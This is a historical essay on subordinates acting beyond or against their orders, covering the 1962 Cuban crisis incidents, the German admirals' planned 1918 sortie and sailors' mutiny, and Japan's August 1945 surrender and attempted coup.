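Captain Charles Maultsby took off for the North Pole at 4:00 a.m., Washington time, on 27 October to collect air samples for monitoring Soviet nuclear tests, as other pilots had done throughout the month. The northern lights prevented him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him but couldn't shoot him down. Two American fighters armed with nuclear warheads took off to guide him home.

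The Strategic Air Command, which operated the aircraft, could follow Maultsby by listening to Soviet air-defence traffic. But the National Security Archive (2008), drawing on Dobbs, found that McNamara did not hear until 13:41, more than an hour and a half after the plane crossed the border. He told Kennedy four minutes later. The handwritten notes in the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* give the same time, and add that General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, had only just found out. Maultsby's commander had not known he was going to the Pole.

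Maultsby was on an approved mission when his U-2 from Alaska went off course, and nobody had told his unit to stop flying. Kennedy's response wrongly implied that an order had been missed: "There's always some sonofab—- who doesn't get the word," in the version printed in ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Once McNamara knew about the flights, he recalled a second U-2 that had already left on the same kind of mission and cancelled the rest. Khrushchev wrote the next day that the Soviets could easily have taken Maultsby's plane "for a nuclear bomber, which might push us to a fateful step".

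A missile test in California went ahead in much the same way. When the alert began, an Atlas intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base was ready for a test the air force had scheduled for later that week. Crews put nuclear warheads on missiles in the surrounding launch sites, nine of them by Krepon's count, but not on the test missile. At 4:00 on 26 October the base launched it over the Pacific. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders in Washington gave no further order for the launch and did not know about it at the time. Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to connect the test with the crisis or wanted to send Moscow a message. The first explanation is enough, since the launch was already scheduled. In 1962 the Soviets had no early-warning satellites that could have detected it.

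Another rocket, a Thor-Delta, was due to leave Cape Canaveral on 24 October on a course towards the Soviet Union. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, noticed and objected to the timing, and the Pentagon postponed the launch. The rocket went up on the 27th, the day of both U-2 incidents and the grenades. Johnson had objected only to the original date. An order to hold every launch until the crisis was over would have stopped both missiles without anyone in Washington needing to know the schedule.

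The managers of Operation Mongoose, the American programme of covert action and sabotage against Cuba, were under pressure to do more. On 4 October they heard that "higher authority" wanted faster progress, according to Teaching American History's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Special Group (Augmented) on Operation MONGOOSE*. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, attended a Mongoose meeting on 26 October, according to a list of documents published by the CIA. The next day Flag Plot logged a report that an unidentified swimmer had tried and failed to attach a mine to a ship in a Cuban harbour.

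The National Security Archive takes the log entry as a sign that sabotage was continuing. That is plausible, but Cuban exile groups also mounted attacks, and an unidentified swimmer could have come from one of them. It is unclear when the White House heard of the attempt. The programme wound down only after the crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

### A local decision to shoot

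Soviet air-defence crews in Cuba had orders to hold their fire unless attacked. According to HistoryNet, Soviet and Cuban troops were tense and expected an American assault at any moment, and many did not understand why Moscow would not let them fire at the U-2s overhead. On 27 October, Soviet crews shot one down over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

A subordinate general in charge of air defence gave the order to fire after failing to reach the Soviet commander in Cuba, according to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016). His standing orders told him to wait. He had put the radar network into full combat mode the night before, and he knew that the plane had passed over a cruise-missile battery near the American base at Guantanamo. This gave him a military reason to fire, although the plane was taking photographs and not attacking him.

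The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, gave Khrushchev a written report at 10:45 the next morning, more than sixteen hours after the shooting. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* listed the regiment, the altitude and the number of missiles, and gave the aim as keeping the photographs out of American hands. It did not mention that anyone had acted without permission, so a reader could easily have taken the shooting for an authorised act.

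That afternoon Malinovsky told the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, "you were too hasty", because an agreement was emerging (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*; Trostnik and Pavlov were code names). This was a mild rebuke for an act that might have started a war. In Feaver's terms, it would have done little to raise a local general's estimate of the chance of punishment. Moscow did tighten control in one respect, by giving Pliyev a specific new task in the same telegram and requiring him to confirm receipt. By the 29th American intelligence had evidence that Cuban forces had orders not to fire at American planes unless fired upon, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting of the Executive Committee*.

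### Kennedy's decision not to strike back

Kennedy and his advisers had planned for the loss of a U-2. On 23 October they expected the Pentagon to respond to a clearly hostile attack by recommending immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to have fired. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* show that Kennedy kept the decision for himself, delegating it to McNamara only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was very clear. Eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy such sites within two hours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*.

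When news of the loss arrived on the afternoon of the 27th, McNamara told Kennedy he didn't know how to interpret it. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the other side had fired the first shot. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to hit the site and reminded Kennedy of what he had agreed to four days earlier, as History News Network recounts. Kennedy put off the decision to see whether the Soviets would fire on the next day's flights and how they would reply to an American offer sent through UN Secretary-General U Thant.

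Kennedy's choice not to retaliate was easy to carry out because the plan required a new decision before anyone could attack. If the eight pilots had had standing permission to retaliate, he would have had to reach them in time to stop them. Instead, he only had to withhold an order, much as nuclear bombers under positive control turn back unless told to go on. He also didn't need inspectors, because his own commanders could tell him whether the aircraft were still on the ground.

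Taylor took the news back to the Joint Chiefs at 18:30 and asked whether they should take out a missile site. "We have little to gain and a lot to lose," LeMay, the air force chief of staff, told him, and General Earle Wheeler, the army chief of staff, agreed. LeMay was pressing that same day for a full air attack on Cuba followed by an invasion, but he thought a strike on one site would invite retaliation for little benefit. Kennedy's restraint therefore held partly because LeMay also opposed a single strike.

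The instructions for the next day were harsher. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*, Kennedy said at 21:00 that if the Soviets fired on American planes again, the air force should take out the anti-aircraft sites once he knew the results of U Thant's talks. The same night, his brother Robert sent for the Soviet ambassador and warned him that the American military wanted to "respond to fire with fire", according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*.

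Sources disagree about what Kennedy ordered the fighters to do. The deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, noted that they would hit Soviet-built MiGs if the MiGs attacked. The National Security Archive says he was mistaken, but he was probably right, because Bundy recorded the same instruction in *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27*, and the record of the evening meeting matches it. Nobody had to act on the instruction, because Khrushchev accepted the American terms on October 28 and the United States flew no reconnaissance over Cuba that day.

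### Removing the missiles

In the same telegram of 28 October that rebuked Pliyev, Malinovsky told him that Moscow had decided to dismantle and remove the R-12 medium-range missiles, and ordered him to begin. The order went to one commander and covered one type of weapon, and Malinovsky asked Pliyev to confirm receipt. Soviet troops had to give up a position they had just spent weeks building, but nobody was shooting at them, and they did not have to judge whether an enemy was keeping its side of the bargain before dismantling a missile.

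The Americans were working out how to check compliance before there was a deal. A paper of 26 October set out how the Soviets could make the missiles and bombers inoperable in ways that aircraft could photograph, by moving them off their bases and then shipping them out or destroying them. On the 29th an American official offered the UN a reconnaissance plane with UN markings. Washington, Moscow and Havana argued at length over UN inspection, and the United States kept relying on its own aerial photographs. One evening McNamara ordered fourteen low-level flights for the next day, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Abeyance and Negotiation*. He also confirmed that the quarantine would resume, but American ships could challenge vessels only by sight and needed the Joint Chiefs' authority to board them.

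Disagreement over the settlement's wording caused more delay than dismantling the missiles. The settlement covered "offensive weapons", but the two governments had not agreed whether that included the Il-28 bombers the Soviets had also sent. Malinovsky's telegram mentioned only the R-12 missiles, so Pliyev could have carried it out fully and left every bomber in Cuba. The two sides did not resolve the bomber dispute until 20 November, according to the Wilson Center, and Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until then.

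### Sagan's argument

Sagan studied the organisations that operated the weapons, whereas strategists of the period mostly treated each superpower as a single rational actor. He compared two competing theories of accidents. One group of researchers held that an organisation can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if its leaders make safety a priority, provide backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have serious accidents whatever their managers did, because their parts affect one another in unforeseen ways (interactive complexity) and there is little time or slack to stop one failure from causing another (tight coupling).

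Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had been no accidental war, but he found a long series of near misses that fitted the theory better. The Vandenberg launch could happen without negligence because one part of the air force was preparing for war while another kept to its test schedule. Safety measures can also add hazards. The fighters sent to protect Maultsby brought nuclear weapons into an encounter in which the only American plane had been unarmed.

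Those who think the safeguards worked can point out that none of these incidents led to war. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, called the president's handling of the crisis "brilliantly controlled". A nuclear exchange would have required several things to go wrong at once, and usually only one or two did. Controllers talked Maultsby home, McNamara recalled the second U-2, and Kennedy had reserved the decision to retaliate for himself.

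How reassuring this is depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three safeguards stand between an incident and a war, and each fails one time in ten. All three fail together once in a thousand incidents, so twenty incidents carry a risk of about 2 per cent. If exhaustion and fear during a crisis raise each failure rate to four in ten, all three fail together in 6.4 per cent of incidents, and the risk over twenty is about 73 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures for October 1962 or can infer them from one crisis that ended peacefully. But the incidents clustered on 27 October, when the same few people dealt with all of them.

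Circumstances that no one had planned also helped prevent disaster. The Soviet fighters could not bring Maultsby down, and Moscow had no satellite to detect the Atlas launch. Sagan's argument seems right about how the incidents arose on the American side. It explains the shooting down of Anderson's plane less well, because a general chose to fire, and a better schedule of flights and tests would not have stopped him.

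Sagan also doubted that organisations learn much from their near misses, because admitting one can harm careers and reputations. McNamara ordered a full air force investigation of Maultsby's flight. Forty-six years later, the air force had not published the results, and the official history of his unit described the flight as "100 per cent successful".

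## The German admirals' planned sortie of October 1918 and the sailors' refusal

In October 1918 the heads of the German navy deliberately exploited a gap in their orders, whereas the gaps in the orders for restraint in October 1962 were mostly oversights. The German government was seeking an armistice and recalled the U-boats to help the negotiations. The admirals obeyed, but they reasoned that their battleships no longer had to protect U-boats and were free for other operations. They planned to send the battleships against the British.

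The admirals reinterpreted the order, and nobody could show that they had broken its wording. A fairer test is whether they knew the order's purpose and whether they kept their plans from the people who had given it.

### The recall of the U-boats

Prince Max of Baden became chancellor in early October, after the army's high command pressed for an armistice to avert a military catastrophe. On 4 October his government sent its request to President Wilson. Officials soon worried that a U-boat would wreck the talks by sinking a liner with Americans aboard.

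In a telegram drafted on 12 October 1918, the German foreign secretary, Wilhelm Solf, told his envoy in Switzerland that the government had already tried to stop sinkings off the American coast. He couldn't guarantee that the order would reach the U-boats in time. The telegram is in the German foreign office's collection *Amtliche Urkunden zur Vorgeschichte des Waffenstillstandes 1918* (1924). Two days before it was drafted, a U-boat had torpedoed the ferry *Leinster* in the Irish Sea, and on 14 October President Wilson demanded an end to attacks on passenger ships.

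Solf also had doubts about his own navy. On 17 October he noted that a good source had told him of a recent order to intensify the U-boat war. The naval staff denied it, and his officials had only that denial to rely on.

Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who had headed the new naval war command since August, argued until 19 October for continuing the U-boat campaign, which the cabinet ended the next day. The recall order required the U-boats to start for home at once and, because of the negotiations, banned all attacks on merchant shipping. They could attack warships on the way back, but only in daylight. The naval staff sent Solf the exact wording of the order in a top-secret letter dated 24 October. The fleet command finished its plan for a battle in the North Sea the same day, but nobody sent the plan to Solf.

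### The plan and what the government knew

On 20 October Scheer told Prince Max that the fleet had regained its operational freedom. According to Hill (1988), in *Signal zur Konterrevolution?*, he left out that he might use this freedom to fight a battle, because he did not think it "opportune" to say so. Hill takes the word from the diary of Ernst von Weizsäcker, a naval officer at army headquarters. Scheer's statement was true, since the surface ships had been sweeping mines and covering the U-boats and could now do something else. But a chancellor with no naval training could easily have heard it as a technical remark.

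Rear Admiral Adolf von Trotha, the fleet's chief of staff, and three other officers started drafting the plan on 10 October, well before the recall. In guidelines dated 15 October, Scheer wrote that the fleet must go into battle, even though this would not decisively change the course of events. On 22 October Scheer's chief of staff, Magnus von Levetzow, delivered the order orally to the fleet's commander, Admiral Franz von Hipper. An online chronology, *Diary October 22, 1918*, gives its wording as "High Seas Fleet shall attack and engage in battle the English Fleet".

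Operations Order No. 19 called for German ships to raid the coast of Flanders and the mouth of the Thames to draw the British Grand Fleet south, across new minefields and a line of waiting U-boats. The main German force would then meet it off the Dutch island of Terschelling. The recalled U-boats were therefore part of the plan, and Hill thinks Scheer already understood that he needed them back before he could fight the battle.

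The clearest evidence that Scheer knew what the government wanted is a meeting on 25 October, when he and Levetzow asked the vice-chancellor, Friedrich von Payer, to break off the talks with Wilson. Payer was standing in for Prince Max, who was ill. Kuhl (2026), in *Die Linie des Aufruhrs*, reports that Payer refused because the government wanted to see the final terms first, and that he warned that the workers were against any act of desperation. Scheer approved the sortie plan two days later.

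In between, the Kaiser had accepted the resignation of General Erich Ludendorff, who effectively ran the army and had called on his troops to fight on. In Feaver's model, the fall of such a powerful general should have made other officers think punishment more likely. According to Epkenhans's *Meuterei der Matrosen 1918*, Scheer took it as encouragement to risk everything, and signed the order on the train back to headquarters. He had told Ludendorff on the 22nd that his own head would roll if the sortie failed, so he seems to have expected punishment for failure, but perhaps not for acting without permission.

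Epkenhans, a German military historian, calls the plan an "Admiralsrebellion" (admirals' rebellion). He writes that the admirals were deliberately vague with the Kaiser and the chancellor, and one senior officer said the matter was none of the chancellor's business. The Kaiser had personally told Scheer to do nothing more without the cabinet's consent. A reformed constitution made the chancellor answerable for military acts of political importance. It came into force on 28 October, a day after Scheer approved the plan but two days before the fleet was due to sail, so he could not use the date as an excuse for going ahead.

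Prince Max's memoirs complicate the charge, because he wrote in them that he would probably have backed the sortie if he had known about it. On 5 October he had told parliament that Germany would fight to the death if Wilson's answer showed a will to destroy it. The government had therefore not ruled out a last battle. But it had kept the decision about when to fight one for itself, and Payer had told Scheer in person that the time had not come.

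### Honour, the future fleet and the chance of winning

Trotha set out the navy's motives in a memorandum of 6 October. He wanted to spare the fleet a shameful end, and he thought that an honourable fight, even to the death, would lead to a new German fleet after the war. Two days later he wrote to Levetzow of the shame of seeing the fleet destroyed from within before it had fought. The army could point to four years of fighting and a victory in the east, while the battleships had spent most of the war in harbour. Epkenhans accepts this explanation. He writes that Scheer and Hipper agreed the operation made little military sense, and that Hipper did not expect to return.

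Hill thinks historians have taken such language too literally. Earlier in the war the Kaiser had repeatedly vetoed a major battle, arguing that Germany should save the fleet until around the time of armistice talks, when a success could improve its position. Many officers must have remembered this. In early October Captain William Michaelis, an official in the navy office, made a more practical case for battle than Trotha's. He admitted that it would be a great gamble, but thought it could relieve the army and raise the country's morale.

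The Allied ships were not all in one place, and Scheer hoped that U-boat ambushes would make up for his smaller numbers. He also expected enough of his ships to survive to support a renewed U-boat campaign. Weizsäcker put the odds at 50 per cent for no result, 40 per cent for a success and 10 per cent for a disaster. Kuhl, however, told The Local that the Germans might have struck heavy blows, but the British would have beaten them in the end and killed most of the sailors.

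Weizsäcker wanted to go ahead with the sortie but tell the government first, and he believed that Scheer could have won Prince Max over. He dismissed Scheer's offer to answer for failure with his head, noting that it would be of no use to the fatherland. Weizsäcker's odds covered only the fighting. He put the chance that the fleet would achieve nothing at one half, but it would still have raided the Thames during peace negotiations. Kuhl points out that the raids could hardly have avoided killing civilians, which would probably have ended the talks after the sinking of the *Leinster*.

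Hill goes further and argues that the naval leaders intended to end the talks, bring down Prince Max and fight on under a tougher government, perhaps a dictatorship. Historians disagree, as Kuhl shows in his chapter of Fischer's *Brennpunkte 1918* (2023). Gerhard Granier and Winfried Baumgart found nothing in the documents to support Hill's view, Holger Herwig agreed with Hill, and Gerhard Groß concluded that the naval command was willing to accept the government's fall without necessarily seeking it.

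Hill explains the missing evidence by saying that the officers could not risk putting such an aim on paper. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit any document that doesn't mention the aim. The meeting with Payer is better evidence, because Scheer asked the government to end the talks, heard its answer, and then approved an operation likely to end them anyway. This firmly supports Groß's reading but only partly supports Hill's, because an officer obsessed with honour might have done the same.

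### How the crews found out

The fleet gathered in Schillig Roads, the anchorage off Wilhelmshaven, on 29 October. The captains learned of the plan that evening and had orders to keep it secret until they sailed the next day. Officially the fleet was going out for manoeuvres.

The sailors had already worked out that a sortie was planned. They had loaded large amounts of coal and ammunition, and the navy had brought worn-out ships back into service. On some ships, men had noticed charts of the English coast. The rear funnels were to be painted red, the German marking for battle. Officers had also talked, and the news spread from ship to ship on the small steamers that carried mail and men on leave.

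The trouble began at about eight that evening in the Third Squadron, whose five battleships each carried about 1,100 men, only 40 or so of them officers. On *Kronprinz Wilhelm*, the crew gathered on the after deck, refused to fall in and demanded to see the captain. They told him they had heard the fleet was to fight the British to avoid being handed over to them and to undermine the government's peace talks. He denied it, but they did not believe him. On *König*, 500 or 600 men assembled after the captain arrested two suspected ringleaders.

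The crowd on *Markgraf* grew from about 50 to about 800. The ship's second-in-command reminded them that the workers' leaders in the new government had warned against laying down arms five minutes too early. A warrant officer assured them that nobody was stupid enough to sail against the British, and said that he would go to the Western Front that very day if he had to. The men replied that they would not. Karl Bock, a stoker who described the scene to his sister a few days later, thought the warrant officer had been drinking.

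At two in the morning the captains learned by radio that sailing was postponed. Hipper tried to take part of the fleet out on the 30th, supposedly for an exercise, which made the unrest worse. On *Thüringen* and *Helgoland*, in another squadron, stokers put out the boiler fires. The mutineers gave in only when torpedo boats came alongside and threatened to sink the ships. By then Hipper could not rely on enough crews for a battle, so he gave up the operation.

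### From Wilhelmshaven to Kiel

The navy arrested about 1,000 men. The Local reports that all of them were sent to Kiel for trial, but Epkenhans describes prisoners from Wilhelmshaven who freed themselves at Bremen railway station on the way to a jail inland. Vice Admiral Hugo Kraft took the Third Squadron to Kiel to calm things down. He had given the impression that he would be lenient, but when the squadron arrived on 1 November, he had many more of its men imprisoned there.

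In Kuhl's account this was the turning point. Until then most of the crews had only refused orders, and many were open to persuasion. Now they had comrades to rescue, and they remembered that Scheer had had two mutineers executed in 1917. On 3 November more than 6,000 people, most of them sailors, met in Kiel to demand peace, freedom and bread. Some armed themselves, marched on the prison and clashed with loyal troops. Seven people died and 29 were wounded.

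By noon the next day the town's commandant had reported that he had no forces left to put down the mutiny. The Local estimates that 40,000 sailors, soldiers and workers held Kiel by then. Gustav Noske, a Social Democrat sent by the government to negotiate, gave most of the sailors leave, hoping to calm them. They carried the revolt across the country. The revolt reached Berlin on 9 November, two days before the armistice, and that day Prince Max announced the Kaiser's abdication and handed over his own office.

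### Whether the sailors were defending the government

Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant at the time, describes the sailors' mutiny in *Arnold Brecht on the November Revolution* (1966) as resistance to "a revolt of the leading naval officers" against the legitimate government. On that view, the sailors upheld civilian control by disobeying their officers.

Kuhl comes close to agreeing and has some good evidence. The complaint on *Kronprinz Wilhelm* about the peace talks comes from a report written the next day by one of the ship's officers, who had no obvious reason to invent a loyal motive for mutineers. Officers wrote nearly all the surviving reports from the squadron. They also dominated the official history of the mutiny for decades, a subject Lübcke has investigated in documents that historians had barely used. Delegates from the crews told the navy office on 7 November that they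 had acted against a plot to spoil the government's peace efforts, but they were less reliable witnesses because by then they were asking that government for support.

Other evidence suggests plainer motives. On *Markgraf* the men shouted that they did not want to be shot to pieces. Some cheered the Bolsheviks, and someone on *Bayern* chalked "Long live the Entente!" in the lavatories, a slogan that did not reflect Prince Max's policy. Epkenhans stresses that the men had endured years of bad food and harsh punishment under officers who lived well, and refused to die for those officers at the last minute.

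The two motives are hard to separate because an early armistice was also the sailors' best chance of surviving. Even if Prince Max had approved the sortie, as he later thought he might have, a great many would probably still have refused, since saving their lives was reason enough. A sailor on the torpedo boat *B 97* wrote home that the mutineers would obey any other order but would not sail under any circumstances, and that if peace did not come soon, "we'll make it ourselves". Knowing that the admirals had gone behind the government's back probably made it easier for the men to act together, because it let them think of their officers as the rebels.

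On 4 November most of the Third Squadron left Kiel for Travemünde, near Lübeck, where the officers told the crews that the government had not permitted them to fly a red flag. The crews had meant to defend the government and were now told they were being disloyal to it, so they sent a delegation to Berlin to ask. The government's representatives backed the officers and stalled, and the crews decided that the government was too weak to control the military. They formed soldiers' councils, took all power from their officers and returned to Kiel under red flags.

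### Refusal by the ranks as a check on commanders

The mutiny stopped a sortie that the cabinet could not have stopped because it did not know about the plan. In Feaver's terms, the admirals were the government's agents and the crews were the admirals' agents. Ministers were unlikely to detect the plan, since they depended on the navy for information about its activities. But Scheer could not hide the preparations from the men who loaded the coal, and he needed the stokers to move the battleships.

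The sailors could stop the sortie without every crew refusing. The torpedo boat crews obeyed when their officers aimed the boats at *Thüringen*, including the crew of *B 97*, whose letter-writer sided with the mutineers. Hipper could force two ships to submit this way, but he could not have taken a fleet into battle under guard.

The sailors' refusal was a crude check on the admirals, though. The crews acted on rumour and inference, despite flat denials from their officers. They happened to be right, but they might also have refused if the fleet really had been going out to exercise. Nobody could confine the refusal to the order that had provoked it, and within two weeks it had helped to bring down the government whose policy it had protected. Soldiers can also refuse a lawful order to pull back, as some Israelis did in 2005 when their government withdrew from Gaza.

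German naval officers remembered the mutiny much more than the plan that caused it. Erich Raeder, who later commanded the navy under Hitler, wrote that the officers had taken a silent oath never to allow another November 1918.

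## Making Japan's armed forces surrender in August 1945

Unlike the German government of October 1918, which learned too late that its admirals were planning a battle, Japan's leaders in August 1945 suspected from the start that their officers might refuse to stop. Richard Frank, a historian of the Pacific war, argues in the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* (2020) that someone with the authority to surrender first had to decide to do it, and the armed forces then had to comply. The armed forces had defied one government after another for at least 15 years. That spring, military leaders had turned down even Emperor Hirohito when he urged a new offensive in China.

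Japan's constitution put the armed forces under the emperor, not the cabinet, as American Heritage's *What Were Japanese Thinking* explains. The army and navy each chose their own minister, and if either minister resigned, the government fell. A cabinet that voted to surrender might therefore fall before it could send the order. The emperor was the supreme commander, but by custom he approved what others had already agreed.

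### Whose order it was

On 9 August, three days after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and hours after the Soviet Union entered the war, six men met to discuss the Allied demand for surrender. The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, the foreign minister and the navy minister would accept it if Japan could keep the throne. The army minister, General Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff, General Yoshijiro Umezu and Admiral Soemu Toyoda, would accept only if Japan could also disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation. The six could act only if they all agreed, so the deadlock went to Hirohito that night. He chose to accept the demand on the sole condition that Japan keep the throne.

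The Allies replied that the emperor would be subject to their supreme commander, and the six split again. On 13 August Hirohito ordered the chiefs of staff to suspend offensive operations during the negotiations, according to Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* (2005). Umezu agreed to hold off unless the enemy attacked. Anami asked Suzuki to wait two more days before taking the dispute back to the emperor. Suzuki refused, though he told a doctor with him that he knew Anami would kill himself.

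The chiefs of staff could normally hold up an imperial conference because the summons needed their signatures. On 14 August, Prime Minister Suzuki's aides avoided this by having the emperor himself summon the six members of the Supreme War Council and the whole cabinet. Hirohito told them that he accepted the Allied reply, and asked the army and navy ministers to help him persuade the troops. The decision to surrender was thus his own, and the cabinet then put it into legal form.

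### The generals' pledge

A group of officers in the Army Ministry were planning to occupy the palace and impose martial law until the emperor changed his mind. Their most radical leaders were Major Kenji Hatanaka and Lieutenant Colonel Jiro Shiizaki. They needed the support of four generals: Anami, Umezu, Takeshi Mori of the Imperial Guard Division, and Shizuichi Tanaka of the Eastern Army, which was responsible for order in Tokyo.

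On 13 August they wrote a false announcement, to be broadcast on the radio at four that afternoon, that the army had received an imperial order and begun new operations against all the Allies. A newspaper reporter asked the cabinet secretary about it, and Umezu stopped it before it was broadcast.

Anami listened to the plotters for two hours that evening without committing himself. At midnight he told their superior, Colonel Okikatsu Arao, that the public would not support a coup and that it would make the homeland harder to defend. He still took Arao to see Umezu at seven the next morning. Umezu flatly refused to take part. Anami also asked Tanaka where the Eastern Army stood. Tanaka kept silent, but his chief of staff answered that the army would need a legal document signed by Anami. Hasegawa thinks this officer might have obeyed such a document, whereas Tanaka was determined to carry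 out the emperor's decision.

Anami never signed an order for a coup. After the imperial conference, he told about twenty young officers that the emperor had addressed him by name and tearfully begged him to endure the decision. He said that anyone who disobeyed would have to go over his dead body. It is unclear how much he had ever wanted a coup. By then he had heard the decision in person, and Umezu had won the senior staff over to his own side.

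The vice-minister then carried round a one-sentence pledge that the army would follow the emperor's decision to the end. By 14:40 Anami, Umezu, the head of military training, the commanders of the two main home armies and the commander of the army's air force had signed it. Umezu had been particularly worried about the air units. After that, any officer who joined a coup would be committing treason against the army's own leaders as well as defying the emperor. Hasegawa thinks the pledge was mainly meant to hold Anami to his word.

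### The night of 14–15 August

Hatanaka and Shiizaki went ahead anyway. Hatanaka asked Tanaka for the Eastern Army's help, and Tanaka sent him away. At the palace, the plotters won over Colonel Toyojiro Haga, whose regiment of guards was on duty there, by falsely telling him that Anami, Umezu, Tanaka and Mori had all joined them.

Some time after one in the morning they went to Mori's office. Mori would not join them, and Hatanaka killed him. Another officer killed Mori's brother-in-law, who was visiting. Hatanaka then put Mori's official stamp on an order that his group had already drafted, Imperial Guards Division Strategic Order No. 584, which told the division to occupy the palace and "protect" the emperor.

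The guards obeyed the order. They disarmed the palace police, blocked the gates and cut nearly all the telephone lines. They also detained eighteen people, including some of the radio staff who had come to record the emperor's surrender announcement. The rebels searched for the recording for hours in the dark, because the city was blacked out against air raids. They didn't know their way around the building, and a chamberlain whom Hatanaka threatened with a sword told them he had no idea where the recording was.

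Mori's chief of staff, Kazuo Mizutani, exposed the forgery. When Hatanaka killed Mori, Mizutani was in his own office, listening to another plotter, Lieutenant Colonel Masataka Ida, explain the plan. Mizutani and Ida then went to the Eastern Army's headquarters and reported the murder. At about three o'clock Ida told Hatanaka that the Eastern Army was coming and urged him to give up. Haga found out that the army did not support the coup and ordered Hatanaka off the palace grounds.

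Hatanaka went to the broadcasting station and demanded airtime at gunpoint, but the staff did not put him on air. At dawn Tanaka drove to the palace and sent the troops back to barracks. Anami killed himself that night, leaving a note that apologised to the emperor for "the great crime", which could mean the defeat, the coup or both. Hatanaka and Shiizaki shot themselves shortly before the broadcast.

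Frank thinks the coup had little chance of success, which seems right once Umezu had refused. It might have gone much further if Anami had signed an order to the Eastern Army. The guards seized the palace because they thought a stamped order came from their generals. They were dangerous for a few hours, but they were easy to bring back under control because they left once they learned that their generals had not ordered it.

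### Refusals from overseas

The pledge covered the generals in Japan. When Umezu's deputy, General Torashiro Kawabe, heard of the emperor's decision, he wrote in his diary that he doubted the commanders overseas would comply. The commanders in China and the Southern Area (most of South-East Asia) soon sent word that they would not. The National WWII Museum estimates that they commanded between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen. About 1.1 million people were in China alone, according to post-war counts that included civilians attached to the forces.

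Anami had worried about these armies when the cabinet discussed the rescript, the emperor's formal proclamation of surrender. The draft admitted that the military situation was getting worse by the day. Anami wanted it to say only that the war had not developed in Japan's favour, and after a heated argument with the navy minister he got his way. He also added a statement that Japan had preserved the *kokutai*, the national order centred on the emperor. Hasegawa believes that Anami knew this was untrue but thought the troops had to believe it to accept defeat.

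Japanese radio played the recording at noon on 15 August. Hirohito told his subjects that Japan had accepted the Allied terms, citing the enemy's cruel new bomb as one reason. He did not tell the troops to cease fire, and that order came only at 16:00 the next day, according to *Japan's Surrender*, a chapter in the official reports of General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander who accepted the surrender.

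Tokyo warned MacArthur that the order would need two to twelve days to take effect, and that nobody could predict when forward troops would get it. The shortest estimate was presumably for Japan itself. The table counts days from 16 August and also gives the dates of the formal surrenders.

| Front | Days needed | Order due to take effect | Formal surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 22 August | 9 September |
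| Bougainville | 8 | 24 August | 6 September |
| New Guinea | 12 | 28 August | 6 September (Wewak area) and 11 September (rest of the mainland) |

Like the negotiators at Ghent, the Japanese government warned its enemy that some of its troops would keep fighting because they had not yet heard the order to stop. Without this warning, MacArthur could have taken an attack in New Guinea on 25 August as a sign of bad faith.

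On 17 August Hirohito sent the armed forces a separate message, in which he gave the Soviet entry into the war as a reason to surrender and did not mention the atomic bombs. Frank attributes the change to the audience, since Soviet armies threatened the commands on the Asian mainland and the bombs did not.

Hirohito also sent members of his family to the main fronts with authority to speak for him. They had to fly through Allied-controlled airspace, so Tokyo sent their itineraries to MacArthur, whose headquarters promised to take every precaution for their safety. In Frank's account, the commanders in China and the south agreed to surrender only after the envoys intervened.

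The emperor also made a relative, Prince Higashikuni, prime minister. An informant quoted in *Decision to End War*, a newspaper report of the time, saw this as a way around the army's veto, because the army could not bring down the new government without offending the emperor.

### Manila and General Order No. 1

MacArthur wanted Japanese representatives in Manila on 17 August to receive his instructions, but the Japanese government replied that it couldn't arrange the flight in time. Kawabe, who had doubted that the overseas armies would obey, left secretly with fifteen others on 19 August in two disarmed bombers painted white with green crosses. Japanese fighters shot at the bombers on the outbound flight, according to an official British account in The Gazette.

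Kawabe asked the Americans for more time before they landed, because he could not say how Japanese soldiers and civilians would react, and they gave him three extra days. The two sides also agreed that Japanese officers would disarm and demobilise their own men under Allied supervision. Anami had insisted on something close to this as a condition of surrender. The Allies had refused to bargain over it, but it suited them because they did not have to take rifles from millions of men themselves. As a result, a Japanese private usually got the order to give up his weapon from an officer he knew.

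Kawabe took home a draft of General Order No. 1, which Japan's high command was to issue in its own name. The text, in the *Directive by President Truman to the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers*, ordered every Japanese commander to cease hostilities at once and have his troops lay down their arms and stay where they were. Under the order, forces in China, Taiwan and northern Indochina were to surrender to Chiang Kai-shek, those in Manchuria, northern Korea, southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands to the Soviet command, and the rest to British, Australian and American commanders.

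The order left much less to local judgement than the orders of 1973 or 1991 did. A Japanese general did not have to decide whether he could advance a little, or which of several rival armies had the right to his weapons. But the high command did not issue it until 2 September, the day of the surrender ceremony in Tokyo Bay and 17 days after the emperor's ceasefire.

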